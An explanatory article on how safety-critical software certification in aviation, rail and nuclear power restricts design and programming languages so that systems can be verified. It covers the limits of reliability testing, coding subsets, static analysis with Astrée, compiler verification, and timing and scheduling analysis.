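# How safety-critical software certification restricts design so that systems can be verified

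## Why testing alone cannot earn approval, and how the rules bind a designer

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It positions the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and keeps trains off occupied track. A company may not put such a system into service until a regulator has formally accepted, on submitted evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. This acceptance is called certification, though nuclear engineers more often call it licensing.

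Much of the evidence comes from verification, the work of showing that a product meets its stated requirements. Verification doesn't show that the requirements were right, so a product can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. Some designs are far easier to verify than others. An engineer can analyse a short program that is written in a strictly defined language and does the same work in the same order every cycle much more fully than one that rearranges itself while running. Since the early 1980s, standards committees have written rules that favour verifiable designs and discourage or exclude others, even where the others would run faster or cost less.

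### A flight control computer, a reactor trip system and a railway interlocking

On a fly-by-wire airliner, electrical signals replace the rods and cables that once joined the pilot's stick to the wings and tail. A flight control computer reads the stick and the sensors ten or more times a second, works out where each control surface should be and commands the actuators. The computer cannot safely stop during flight. The manufacturer applies for approval to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and first agrees with the agency on a written plan for developing and verifying the software. It then has to produce the requirements, code, reviews and test results it promised in the plan.

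A reactor trip system compares temperatures, pressures and neutron readings with fixed limits. When a reading crosses a limit, the system releases the control rods and stops the chain reaction. Because it rarely has to act, the natural measure of its reliability is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when needed. The plant's operator has to convince the national nuclear regulator that this probability is low enough.

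A railway interlocking sits between the signaller and the track. It clears a signal only if the points ahead are correctly set and locked, and no other train holds a conflicting route. Unlike an aircraft, a railway has a safe state, with every signal at red and every train stopped, so designers can turn many faults into delays. The fault they fear is a signal that wrongly shows green. The European rules are in *Railway Applications* (2023), a standard from the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) that is better known by its number, EN 50716. For software at any of the standard's four safety grades, an assessor from outside the project team must judge whether it is fit for its purpose.

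### How long a failure-free test would have to run

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to measure software's reliability by running it for a long time and counting the failures.

Software faults are present from the first day rather than caused by wear, and for a given input and internal state the program is either right or wrong. Failures appear random because weather, sensors and pilots supply unpredictable inputs. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of triggering a fault, and K inputs arrive every hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), where Kp is the failure rate per hour, usually written λ.

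Now suppose a test lasts T hours and nothing goes wrong. Software with failure rate λ would get through such a test with probability e^(−λT), and worse software would get through less often. A tester who wants to claim, with confidence 1 − α, that the true rate is no higher than λ needs that probability to be no more than α. Setting e^(−λT) equal to α and solving for T gives the shortest test that will do:

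T = −ln(α)/λ

The failure rate people quote most often in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate with 99% confidence (α = 0.01), a test must run for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, because −ln(α) is about 4.6.

| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free test needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 hours, about six months |
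| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 hours, about 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million hours, about 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion hours, about 525,000 years |

Testing several copies at once shortens the calendar time, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli took a slightly stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated the expected wait for a single failure. It is about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and still 114 years with 10,000. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive to test that using more than ten copies is rarely feasible.

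Passenger flights would not supply enough hours either. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as a sensible target because it means roughly a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Such a fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time. Even if it never had a failure, its entire working life would provide only about a fiftieth of the evidence needed, and that evidence would not be complete until the aircraft had retired.

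Asking for less than 99% confidence helps very little. Littlewood and Strigini treated the problem in the Bayesian way, in which an observer revises an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. An observer who begins with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours of flawless testing give even odds that the next thousand will also be flawless. Even odds for a billion hours require a billion hours of testing. The observer could start with a strong opinion, but the result would then depend mainly on that opinion. To arrive at a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer must have believed beforehand that the median was roughly a million.

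Modest reliability claims require much less testing, particularly for systems that rarely have to act. For a trip system, the tester counts demands instead of hours. Supporting a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, or about a month at one a minute. Butler and Finelli found the same effect when they varied how often a system takes an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could reach their target in 1.32 years. But a flight control computer cannot work with only one input a day. In either case, the tests support the claim only if they resemble what the system will meet in service, which is hard to establish.

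### Why the shortcuts do not work

Engineers proposed several ways around this problem. One, called reliability growth modelling, was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on published data from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. But the flight target, for software taking ten inputs a second, is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

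Littlewood and Strigini explained why testing has diminishing returns. Faults that frequently cause errors are found early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find and improve the program less when removed. They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A bad fix can also make a program worse by any amount, so a careful tester who changes the software has to rebuild much of the confidence in it.

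A more ambitious proposal was to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, then have the versions vote on the output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, and run once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the chance could lie anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini gave one reason for this. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. They accepted that writing several versions improves reliability, but by much less than a calculation assuming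 independence predicts.

Testing whether versions fail independently also takes too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times lower than the true rate.

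Even a perfect record for a development method leaves some chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini applied the standard result that, after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. They also doubted that anyone could document the ten successes, because there was little quantitative evidence that products built with most methods had met their targets.

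Mathematical proof does better than testing, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any.

No single source of evidence can support a claim of 10⁻⁹, and Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining sources would raise the level that can be claimed only slightly. Reviewers therefore also have to read the requirements and the code, trace the links between them, analyse what the program could do as well as what it did in tests, and examine how the team worked. Because testing is not enough, the design has to make this review possible. Littlewood and Strigini listed habits that help: avoiding needless complexity,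 reusing designs with a known record, changing a little at a time, and putting the safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler went further and argued that formal verification will be tractable only for a system that engineers have designed to suit it.

Nobody in this literature claims that good design and careful review demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that guidelines on good practice fall far short of doing so. CENELEC's committee similarly admits in its introduction to the railway standard that nobody knows how to prove safety-related software free of faults once it reaches a reasonable complexity. Certification of the most critical software therefore rests on a judgement that a design that people can check, and have checked thoroughly, is good enough.

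### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers who prefer checkable designs often say that critical software should be deterministic. They use the word for two different properties, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

Repeatable output means that the same inputs and internal state always give the same result. Without it, passing a test is weak evidence that the program will pass the same test again, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure. Butler and Finelli relied on this property when they treated a program as either right or wrong for a given input.

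Bounded timing means every computation finishes within a limit known in advance. A flight control computer that calculates the correct elevator position half a second late has failed.

A program can have repeatable output without bounded timing, and vice versa. A program that searches until it finds the single right answer gives repeatable output but may run for an unpredictable time. One that averages random samples for exactly five milliseconds has bounded timing but gives a different answer each run.

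### The standards and their grades

The main aviation document is DO-178C, from RTCA, a US standards body. RTCA's European counterpart publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first version appeared in 1982, and a complete rewrite followed in 1992. A joint committee finished the current revision in 2011, and regulators officially recognized it in 2013. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives the applicant must meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools.

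| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The biggest increase is from level D to level C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. At level D, the evidence covers the software's overall requirements and whether the finished program meets them. From level C upward, it also covers the detailed requirements and the software's internal structure. Levels B and A have nearly the same number of objectives, but level A requires a stricter measure of test coverage and more checking by people who did not write the item.

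DO-178C does not require level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, although Rapita's table also lists a failure rate for each level and gives 10⁻⁹ for A. The figure comes from FAA guidance on aircraft systems and applies to catastrophic failure conditions of the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini, quoting the figure, added that it excludes software faults. The committee behind the 1985 version of the standard had looked for a numerical target for software and given up, because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces a more recent version of that statement, which gives the same reason for omitting guidance on predicting software reliability.

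Littlewood and Strigini objected to leaving software out of the 10⁻⁹ figure. They argued that if the figure comes from an analysis of risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults, and that the total is unsupported without software. They also supplied the aviation industry's best reply. Certification had never put numbers on design faults in hardware either, and it was plausible that simple, slowly changing designs were almost certainly correct. Because that reply assumes simplicity, it gets weaker as designers move more functions into software.

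The corresponding standard for nuclear plants is IEC 60880, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers software for functions in category A, the highest safety category, such as shutting down the reactor. A separate standard covers software for functions in categories B and C, which are less important to safety.

On the railways, EN 50716 replaces both EN 50128, which most of the literature still names, and a companion standard for software on board trains. CENELEC gave national bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, and suppliers may still treat software developed under the older ones as compliant. The five grades in EN 50716 are Basic Integrity, the lowest, and safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, of which 4 is the strictest. SIL 1 and SIL 2 call for the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4, so in practice there are fewer distinct grades.

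### An objective, a direct requirement and a rating

The three industries restrict designers by different means, and the difference matters whenever someone claims that a standard "bans" a technology.

DO-178C binds a designer through objectives. It has no list of forbidden constructions, because the committee that wrote it had instructions to keep the objectives independent of technology. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C, noted that even the activities the document describes are only suggestions. An applicant may propose others, subject to the regulator's approval. At level D, for instance, the objectives require the applicant to show that the software's requirements comply with the system's requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each one traces back to its origin. At level A, the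 tests must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome, a measure called MC/DC.

An objective of this kind excludes a design without naming it. If nobody can write down in advance what a component should do in each situation, its behaviour cannot be traced to a requirement, and the applicant cannot produce the evidence however well the component performs. It therefore matters whether these are the right objectives, but Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation, in DO-178C or its supporting document, of why a given set of objectives should be sufficient for the conclusion it supports. They also found that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process to get the system's requirements right.

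Nuclear rules tend to state requirements on the system directly, and a regulator then judges whether the operator's case meets them. Littlewood and Strigini give a British example. Draft guidance from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in 1991 held that nobody may assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. This limit is close to what testing can support, and it affects the design of the whole plant. An operator who needs a failure probability of one in ten million cannot get it by writing better software or testing for longer, so the plant needs a second, separate means of shutting down. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ to reach that figure is legitimate only if the two systems fail independently, an assumption that did not hold for the voting programs. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly independent channels at once, would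 make the combined probability of failure higher than the product. The regulator therefore has to judge how different the two systems are, because there is no formula for deciding it.

The railway standard rates individual techniques. For each grade its tables give one of five marks:

- M: mandatory.
- HR: highly recommended. A supplier who leaves the technique out must record why and what replaces it.
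- R: recommended.
- A dash: no recommendation for or against.
- NR: positively not recommended. A supplier who uses the technique must record the reason.

Backward recovery, dynamic reconfiguration and machine learning are among the techniques marked NR from SIL 1 to SIL 4. In backward recovery, software that detects an error returns to an earlier saved state. This is probably discouraged because an interlocking that returned to its state of ten seconds ago might hold an outdated record of the track, as trains could have moved since. In dynamic reconfiguration, a system reassigns its functions among its parts while running, so it may enter an arrangement that nobody tested.

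"Not recommended" is nevertheless weaker than a ban, since the scale has a mark for compulsory use but none for prohibition. On paper, the requirement for using an NR technique is the same as for omitting an HR one. The supplier must write a rationale in the quality assurance plan or a document attached to it. The standard also allows techniques that its tables do not mention, if the supplier can justify them.

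The mark gets its force from the way the standard treats the assessor. For many tasks, CENELEC lists approved combinations of techniques. One combination for software architecture at SIL 3 and SIL 4 consists of defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured method and one further technique from a short list. If a supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and may check only that the team applied it correctly. If the supplier uses some other set and can justify it, the assessor "may" find it acceptable. A supplier who departs from the list therefore risks failing to convince the assessor late in an expensive project. For that reason, a cautious project manager will often treat NR as a prohibition. But a supplier with a good enough argument can still gain approval, and the standard leaves the assessor to judge the argument's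 strength.

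## Choosing a programming language and restricting it

The choice of programming language determines much of what reviewers can later check. Every widely used language allows programs that nobody can fully analyse, so a safety project usually forbids part of the language it chooses. Engineers call what remains a language subset. Its main purpose is to make static analysis work. Static analysis means examining a program without running it, to establish properties of all its possible executions.

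### Features that defeat an analysis

Recursion, in which a function calls itself, makes it hard to work out how large the stack can grow. The stack is the area of memory where a computer keeps the local variables of every function call that has not yet finished. If a program has no recursion, an engineer can draw its calls as a tree, add up the memory along each branch, and take the largest total as the most stack the program can need. Recursion makes that total depend on how many times the function calls itself, which often depends on the data. On a small embedded computer, a stack that outgrows its space can overwrite other variables without warning.

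Dynamic memory allocation prevents a similar limit on the use of the rest of memory. The program claims memory while it runs and is supposed to release it afterwards. *Review Guidelines on Software Languages for Use in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (1996), by Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, warns that the code may fail to release a block on one of its normal paths, or that something may interrupt it before it reaches the release. In both cases, usable memory eventually runs out and the safety functions stop. If a designer cannot avoid allocation, the guidelines recommend that the program release everything it claimed in a cycle by the end of that cycle.

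A pointer holds the address of a variable, and the program can change the variable through it. This interferes with data flow analysis, which traces where each value came from. If a statement writes through a pointer that might hold any of fifty addresses, the analyser has to assume that any of those fifty variables may have changed. Hecht and colleagues would allow pointers only where there is no reasonable alternative, and would have the program check each address before using it.

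C has a deeper problem, undefined behaviour. For some operations, such as writing past the end of an array, the C standard prescribes no result, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. The Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris give a five-line example in their paper *Astrée*. A program sets a variable to 1, then writes past the end of a four-element array and happens to change that variable to zero. The next line divides by the variable, which looks safe in the source code. After such an error, engineers cannot rely on any conclusion they draw from reading the source.

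Exceptions and dynamic dispatch cause trouble mainly for structural coverage, the measure of how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. When a function throws an exception, control jumps to a handler that may be several callers away, so almost every call has an extra exit to test. With dynamic dispatch, an object-oriented program selects at run time which version of a function to call. One line of source may therefore call any of a dozen functions, and a test that executes the line exercises only one. Hecht and colleagues wanted dynamic dispatch restricted or eliminated, but they encouraged the use of exceptions in the language Ada, presumably because a protection system has to cope with abnormal conditions.

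### The rules in aviation, rail and nuclear power

DO-178C leaves the choice of language features to the applicant, so at levels A to C the applicant writes its own coding standard and must show that the source code follows it. The coding standard must name the language or subset and cite a document that defines its behaviour unambiguously, which may mean excluding some features.

DO-332, a 2011 supplement on object-oriented code, permits dynamic dispatch and dynamic allocation but adds an objective for each. An applicant can avoid the extra work by not using these features. For dispatch, the applicant must show that an object of a derived type can safely stand in for its parent type, either by formal proof, by running all the parent's tests on the derived type, or by testing every function that each call could reach. For allocation, the applicant must show that the memory manager cannot,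 among other failures, run out of memory, hand out a block that is still in use, or take an unbounded time to respond.

The railway rules are more specific about the language itself. Table A.15 of CENELEC's standard lists seven properties of a suitable language. One is a documented and defined operational semantics, an exact account of what each language element does when it runs, which is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. The other six, including strong typing and support for static analysis, are highly recommended at every SIL. An annex also favours languages without dynamic allocation, unconditional jumps or recursion. C and Ada have all three, so in practice the supplier has to exclude them with a coding standard. A coding standard and defined control of global variables are mandatory at SIL 3 and 4.

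For nuclear plants, IEC 60880 has a clause on languages, translators and tools. CENELEC adopted the standard unchanged in Europe as *Nuclear power plants* (2009). Its annex of detailed requirements and recommendations for design and implementation is normative, so suppliers must comply with it. The annex on languages and translators is only informative.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid a contractor for the guidance by Hecht and colleagues, whose opinions are not necessarily the commission's. The guidance breaks general qualities down into rules that auditors can check. For example, reliability requires predictable use of memory, which requires avoiding dynamic allocation, and in C that means not calling the function `malloc`. For Ada, the guidance strongly discourages tasking, in which parts of a program run concurrently, because it makes the order of execution uncertain.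 It also strongly discourages switching off the language's run-time checks. The NRC's *Review guidelines for software languages for use in nuclear power plant safety* records a later revision that covers more of the languages engineers use to program industrial controllers.

### MISRA C, SPARK and Rust

MISRA C is a set of rules for C that a British motor-industry consortium first published in 1998. A team may depart from most of them if it records a justification. Some of the rules are undecidable, so no tool can correctly determine whether every program complies with them. The ban on undefined behaviour is one of these, and a team that claims to comply with it needs an analyser that does much more than search the text for forbidden words.

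SPARK is a subset of Ada with a proof tool. Ada lets a programmer declare that a temperature lies between 0 and 1,000, and the running program checks this. SPARK's tool tries to prove before the program runs that no such check can fail. It can also prove that code meets a written specification.

Rust is a newer language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe".

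| | MISRA C | SPARK | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dynamic allocation | Forbidden | Allowed in recent versions, under ownership rules | Allowed, under ownership rules |
| Array index out of range | Forbidden, but a separate tool has to find it | The tool must prove that it cannot happen | The program normally stops when it happens |

Stopping the program is much better than corrupting memory, but it is not acceptable for a flight control computer. A Rust project that needs a stack or memory bound also has to set its own rules against recursion and allocation, as a C project does.

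Rust's standing in certified work depends heavily on Ferrocene, a version of the compiler that the German company Ferrous Systems sells with safety evidence. According to the company's *Ferrocene 26.05.0*, the testing body TÜV SÜD has qualified the compiler for the strictest grade of the car standard ISO 26262 (ASIL D), for SIL 3 under the general industrial standard IEC 61508, and for medical software. Qualification means that an assessor accepts the tool for a stated use, but products built with it still need their own approval. For aircraft, the company claims only that the compiler "supports" customers' own efforts toward DO-178C level C. As of *Ferrocene 25.08.0*, the company was still looking for partners to take on rail and aerospace qualification.

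Programs also depend on library code, whose certification lags behind the compiler's. A subset of Rust's core library is certified to SIL 2 and to ASIL B, which is two grades below the strictest for cars. *Ferrocene 26.02.0 adds automotive core certification* (Williams, 2026) reported the ASIL B certification as new that year. The Rust Project, in its plans for 2026, describes the language as ready for SIL 1 and 2 "today" and lists support for measuring MC/DC as a goal. Because level A requires MC/DC, a team that chose Rust for a flight control computer now would have to produce much of the evidence itself.

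### One routine, before and after

Suppose a protection system averages temperature readings, each between 0 and 1,000. The first version below stores every reading in newly allocated memory and adds them up by recursion.

```c
struct node { int value; struct node *next; };
static struct node *head = NULL;
static int count = 0;

static int sum(const struct node *n)
{
    return (n == NULL) ? 0 : n->value + sum(n->next);
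}

int average(int v)
{
    struct node *n = malloc(sizeof *n);
    n->value = v;
    n->next = head;
    head = n;
    count = count + 1;
    return sum(head) / count;
}
```

The first version will pass any short test. But at ten readings a second and eight bytes per reading, it uses up a megabyte in about three and a half hours. The stack will probably overflow sooner, because `sum` calls itself once for every reading since the system started. The second version keeps only the last eight readings.

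```c
#define N 8
static int reading[N];
static int next = 0;

int average(int v)
{
    int total = 0;
    reading[next] = v;
    next = (next + 1) % N;
    for (int i = 0; i < N; i++) {
        total = total + reading[i];
    }
    return total / N;
}
```

An engineer can now prove several things from the source alone. The routine's permanent data occupy nine integers. It calls no other routines, so it uses a small, constant amount of stack. The variable `next` starts at zero and is afterwards always the remainder of a division by eight, so it stays between 0 and 7 and every array access is in range. If each reading is at most 1,000, the total is at most 8,000 and cannot overflow. The loop runs exactly eight times, which the next section's timing analysis depends on.

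The two versions are not equivalent, because the second depends on someone's decision that eight readings are enough. The second also has a fault that none of these proofs reveals. Its array starts full of zeros, so the first seven averages are too low, and a reactor overheating at start-up would appear cooler than it was.

### Proving Airbus flight control code free of run-time errors

The reasoning about `next` and the total is simple enough to automate. Astrée, a static analyser that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001, does it for whole programs. It is designed to prove that a program has no run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-range array accesses. An arithmetic overflow led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

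Astrée uses a method called abstract interpretation. For each point in the program, it computes a set certain to contain every value a variable could have there. The simplest such set is an interval. If the interval for a divisor excludes zero, the division is safe. Otherwise, Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false because the interval can be wider than the true range. Within its assumptions about the inputs, the tool never misses a possible run-time error.

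The method depended on the restrictions. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues explain in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that the tool in effect replaced each function call with the function's body, which might never end if the function called itself. They therefore excluded recursion, along with dynamic allocation, backward jumps and calls to C libraries. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe other features of Airbus's code that helped. Designers fixed the order of execution in advance, no task could interrupt another, and loops were short. The length of a flight also limited the number of clock cycles, so the analyser could show that small rounding errors would not build up into an overflow.

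| Program | Lines of C | Analysis time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340 primary flight control, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| Three embedded control programs | 70,000 | 46 min | 0 |
| | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 0 |
| | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 0 |
| Airbus A380 flight control | about 1,000,000 | 14 h | 0 |

The A340 figures come from École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the next three rows from Cousot and colleagues, and the A380 time from the IEEE Control Systems Society. Cousot (2007) gives the size of the A380 code.

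Reaching zero alarms took work. Delmas and Souyris analysed an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines, and their first run of Astrée produced 467 alarms. Astrée badly overestimated the output of one frequently used routine, and its developers added an option that reduced the count to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a routine that looks up values in a table. Astrée's analysis did not preserve the fact that two positions in the table always differ by one, so it reported a possible division by zero. The engineers added an instruction to treat each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

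At least one of the 11 was genuine. The program checked two hardware inputs, then read them again and divided by their sum. The inputs could change between the two readings, so the check did not ensure that the division was safe. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the count to zero.

The zeros in the table therefore come from a tool and a programming style that people had adapted to each other. The École Normale Supérieure reports that a typical general-purpose analyser raises false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would leave engineers with 1,000 alarms to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations. A program that does not fit the tool can still raise many alarms after years of work on the analyser. ANR's *INS*, a project description from the French national research agency, reports that after four years of development, a successor to Astrée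 could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program made of interacting processes, "albeit with many alarms".

Astrée is now a commercial product. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* lists C++ among the languages it covers, and a reseller's page, Indes' *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, says it also supports dynamic allocation and recursion. However, accepting such programs is easier than analysing them without false alarms, and the zero false-alarm counts above come from code without those features.

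### When the compiler makes a mistake

All this analysis concerns source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler makes from it. Compilers contain faults too. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in a range of compilers by testing them with randomly generated C programs.

The usual defence is to test the object code as well. At level A, DO-178C also requires the applicant to separately verify any compiler-generated object code that can't be traced directly to the source, such as an array check that the programmer never wrote. Many projects therefore turn off most of the compiler's optimisations, which rearrange code and make it harder to trace, and accept a slower program.

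Xavier Leroy and colleagues took a more radical approach with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the object code behaves as the source code prescribes, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour. An analyser like Astrée can help to establish that condition. Yang's team spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert generate wrong code, and found faults only in parts that the proof did not cover. The proof still does not cover the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program.

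### Rules with little evidence behind them

Some coding rules are based on measurement, and others on established opinion. Hecht and colleagues cite studies of software failures to support their advice on preventing mismatched arguments between functions. They support their advice against unstructured jumps by citing Edsger Dijkstra and military standards that had discouraged the practice for more than two decades. These sources show that the opinion was well settled, but they don't measure how many faults the rule prevents.

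Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tried to measure the benefit directly in a 2009 study that compared violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C with the locations of known faults in two industrial projects. Only 10 of the standard's more than one hundred rules were significant predictors of where the faults were.

This weakens the claim that following MISRA C as a whole makes programs less faulty. It is weaker evidence against rules that exist to make an analysis possible. Even if recursion had no association with faults, a project that bounds its stack by adding up a call tree would still have to avoid it. Rules that no analysis depends on need some other justification. Boogerd and Moonen also pointed out that any edit can introduce a new fault, so a team that rewrites old, working code only to satisfy such rules may make it worse.

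## Making execution time predictable

A late command from a flight control computer can be worse than no command. Suppose an aircraft's nose is rocking up and down once a second. An elevator movement meant to damp the rocking will make it worse if it comes half a second late, because the nose will already be moving the other way. Engineers therefore need to know, before the aircraft flies, the longest time each program can take to run.

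The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. The averaging routine in the previous section is easy to analyse in one respect, because its loop always runs eight times. The hardware is harder to analyse. A modern processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A read that finds its data in the cache might take 2 clock cycles, while one that has to go to main memory might take 50, and the source code does not show which will happen.

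### Finding the longest time

A static timing analyser works on the object code, since that is what the hardware runs. It traces the possible paths through the program, applies the limits on each loop, and uses abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, to work out which data is certain to be in the cache at each point. Then it finds the path that takes the longest to run.

Suppose each pass through the averaging loop costs 6 cycles plus one read from the array, and the rest of the routine costs 30. An analyser that can establish nothing about the cache has to charge 50 cycles for every read:

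30 + 8 × (6 + 50) = 478 cycles

A processor fetches memory in blocks called cache lines. If the whole array fits in one line, only the first read has to go to main memory, and the other seven cost 2 cycles each:

30 + 8 × 6 + 50 + 7 × 2 = 142 cycles

On a simple processor both bounds are safe, but the first makes the designer reserve more than three times as much processor time. On some complex processors, assuming the slowest time for every read is unsafe, because a fast read can change the order in which the processor handles later instructions and make the whole sequence slower. The analyser therefore needs an accurate model of the processor, and manufacturers don't always publish enough detail to build one.

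Engineers can instead run the code on the real hardware, record the longest time they see, and add a margin. This needs no model, but the tests may never have combined the longest path with the worst state of the cache, so engineers must judge how large the margin should be. Some tools measure short stretches of code and add up the times along the longest path. This can reveal a slow combination that no single test ran, provided the tests triggered the worst time for each stretch.

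### A fixed timetable

Once engineers have a worst-case execution time (WCET) for every task, they can write a timetable in advance. Suppose task 1 takes at most 2 ms and must run every 10 ms, task 2 takes at most 5 ms and must run every 20 ms, and task 3 takes at most 8 ms and must run every 40 ms. The designer divides time into 10 ms frames and repeats the same four frames indefinitely.

| Frame | Tasks | Time used | Time idle |
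|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | 1 and 2 | 7 ms | 3 ms |
| 10–20 ms | 1 and 3 | 10 ms | 0 ms |
| 20–30 ms | 1 and 2 | 7 ms | 3 ms |
| 30–40 ms | 1 | 2 ms | 8 ms |

A reviewer can check this schedule by adding up each row. Tasks always run in the same order and cannot interrupt one another, so each task finishes writing its results before the next one reads them.

The processor works for 26 of every 40 ms, or 65% of the time. If task 3 needs one more millisecond, the work in the second frame takes 11 ms and overruns. Moving task 3 to the fourth frame doesn't help, because task 1 also runs there and together they take 11 ms. The computer has 14 ms to spare in each cycle, but no single gap is long enough for task 3. Someone has to split task 3 into two parts by hand, decide what the first part must save for the second, and verify the result again. A small change to one task can therefore force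 a redesign of the timetable.

### Scheduling by priority

A priority-based scheduler would accommodate the extra millisecond. It lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one, which resumes later. If the tasks that run most often have the highest priority, task 1 runs from 0 to 2 ms and task 2 from 2 to 7 ms. Task 3 then starts, pauses for task 1 between 10 and 12 ms, and finishes at 18 ms, before its deadline at 40 ms.

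Engineers can calculate this without drawing a timeline. If task 3 needs C milliseconds of processor time, its response time R is the smallest solution of

R = C + 2⌈R/10⌉ + 5⌈R/20⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and each rounded value is the number of times task 1 or task 2 can run before task 3 finishes. With C = 9, an engineer tries R = 9 and gets 16, then tries 16 and gets 18. Trying 18 gives 18 again, so R is 18 ms. Task 3's execution time could grow to 22 ms without missing its deadline, but the processor would then be busy all the time.

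The example works this well because each period is a multiple of the shorter ones. For independent tasks with any periods, C. L. Liu and James Layland proved in 1973 that n tasks will meet their deadlines if they use no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1) of the processor. This limit is 78% for three tasks and falls toward 69% as the number of tasks grows. Some sets of tasks above the limit also meet their deadlines, but confirming this requires a separate calculation for each set.

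The designer gives up the fixed order of execution in exchange for this flexibility. If task 2 finishes early in one cycle, task 3 starts early, and task 1 interrupts it at a different instruction. If the interruption falls between two related writes, task 1 reads one new value and one old one. Thousands of tests may pass without an interruption at that point.

A lock on the shared data prevents the mixture but makes tasks wait. In 1997, the Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly reset itself because a low-priority task held a lock that a high-priority task needed, while medium-priority tasks kept the low-priority one from running. Interruptions also disturb the cache, so a WCET measured with the task running alone may be too short. Static analysis gets harder too, which helps explain the many alarms that Astrée's successor raised on interacting processes.

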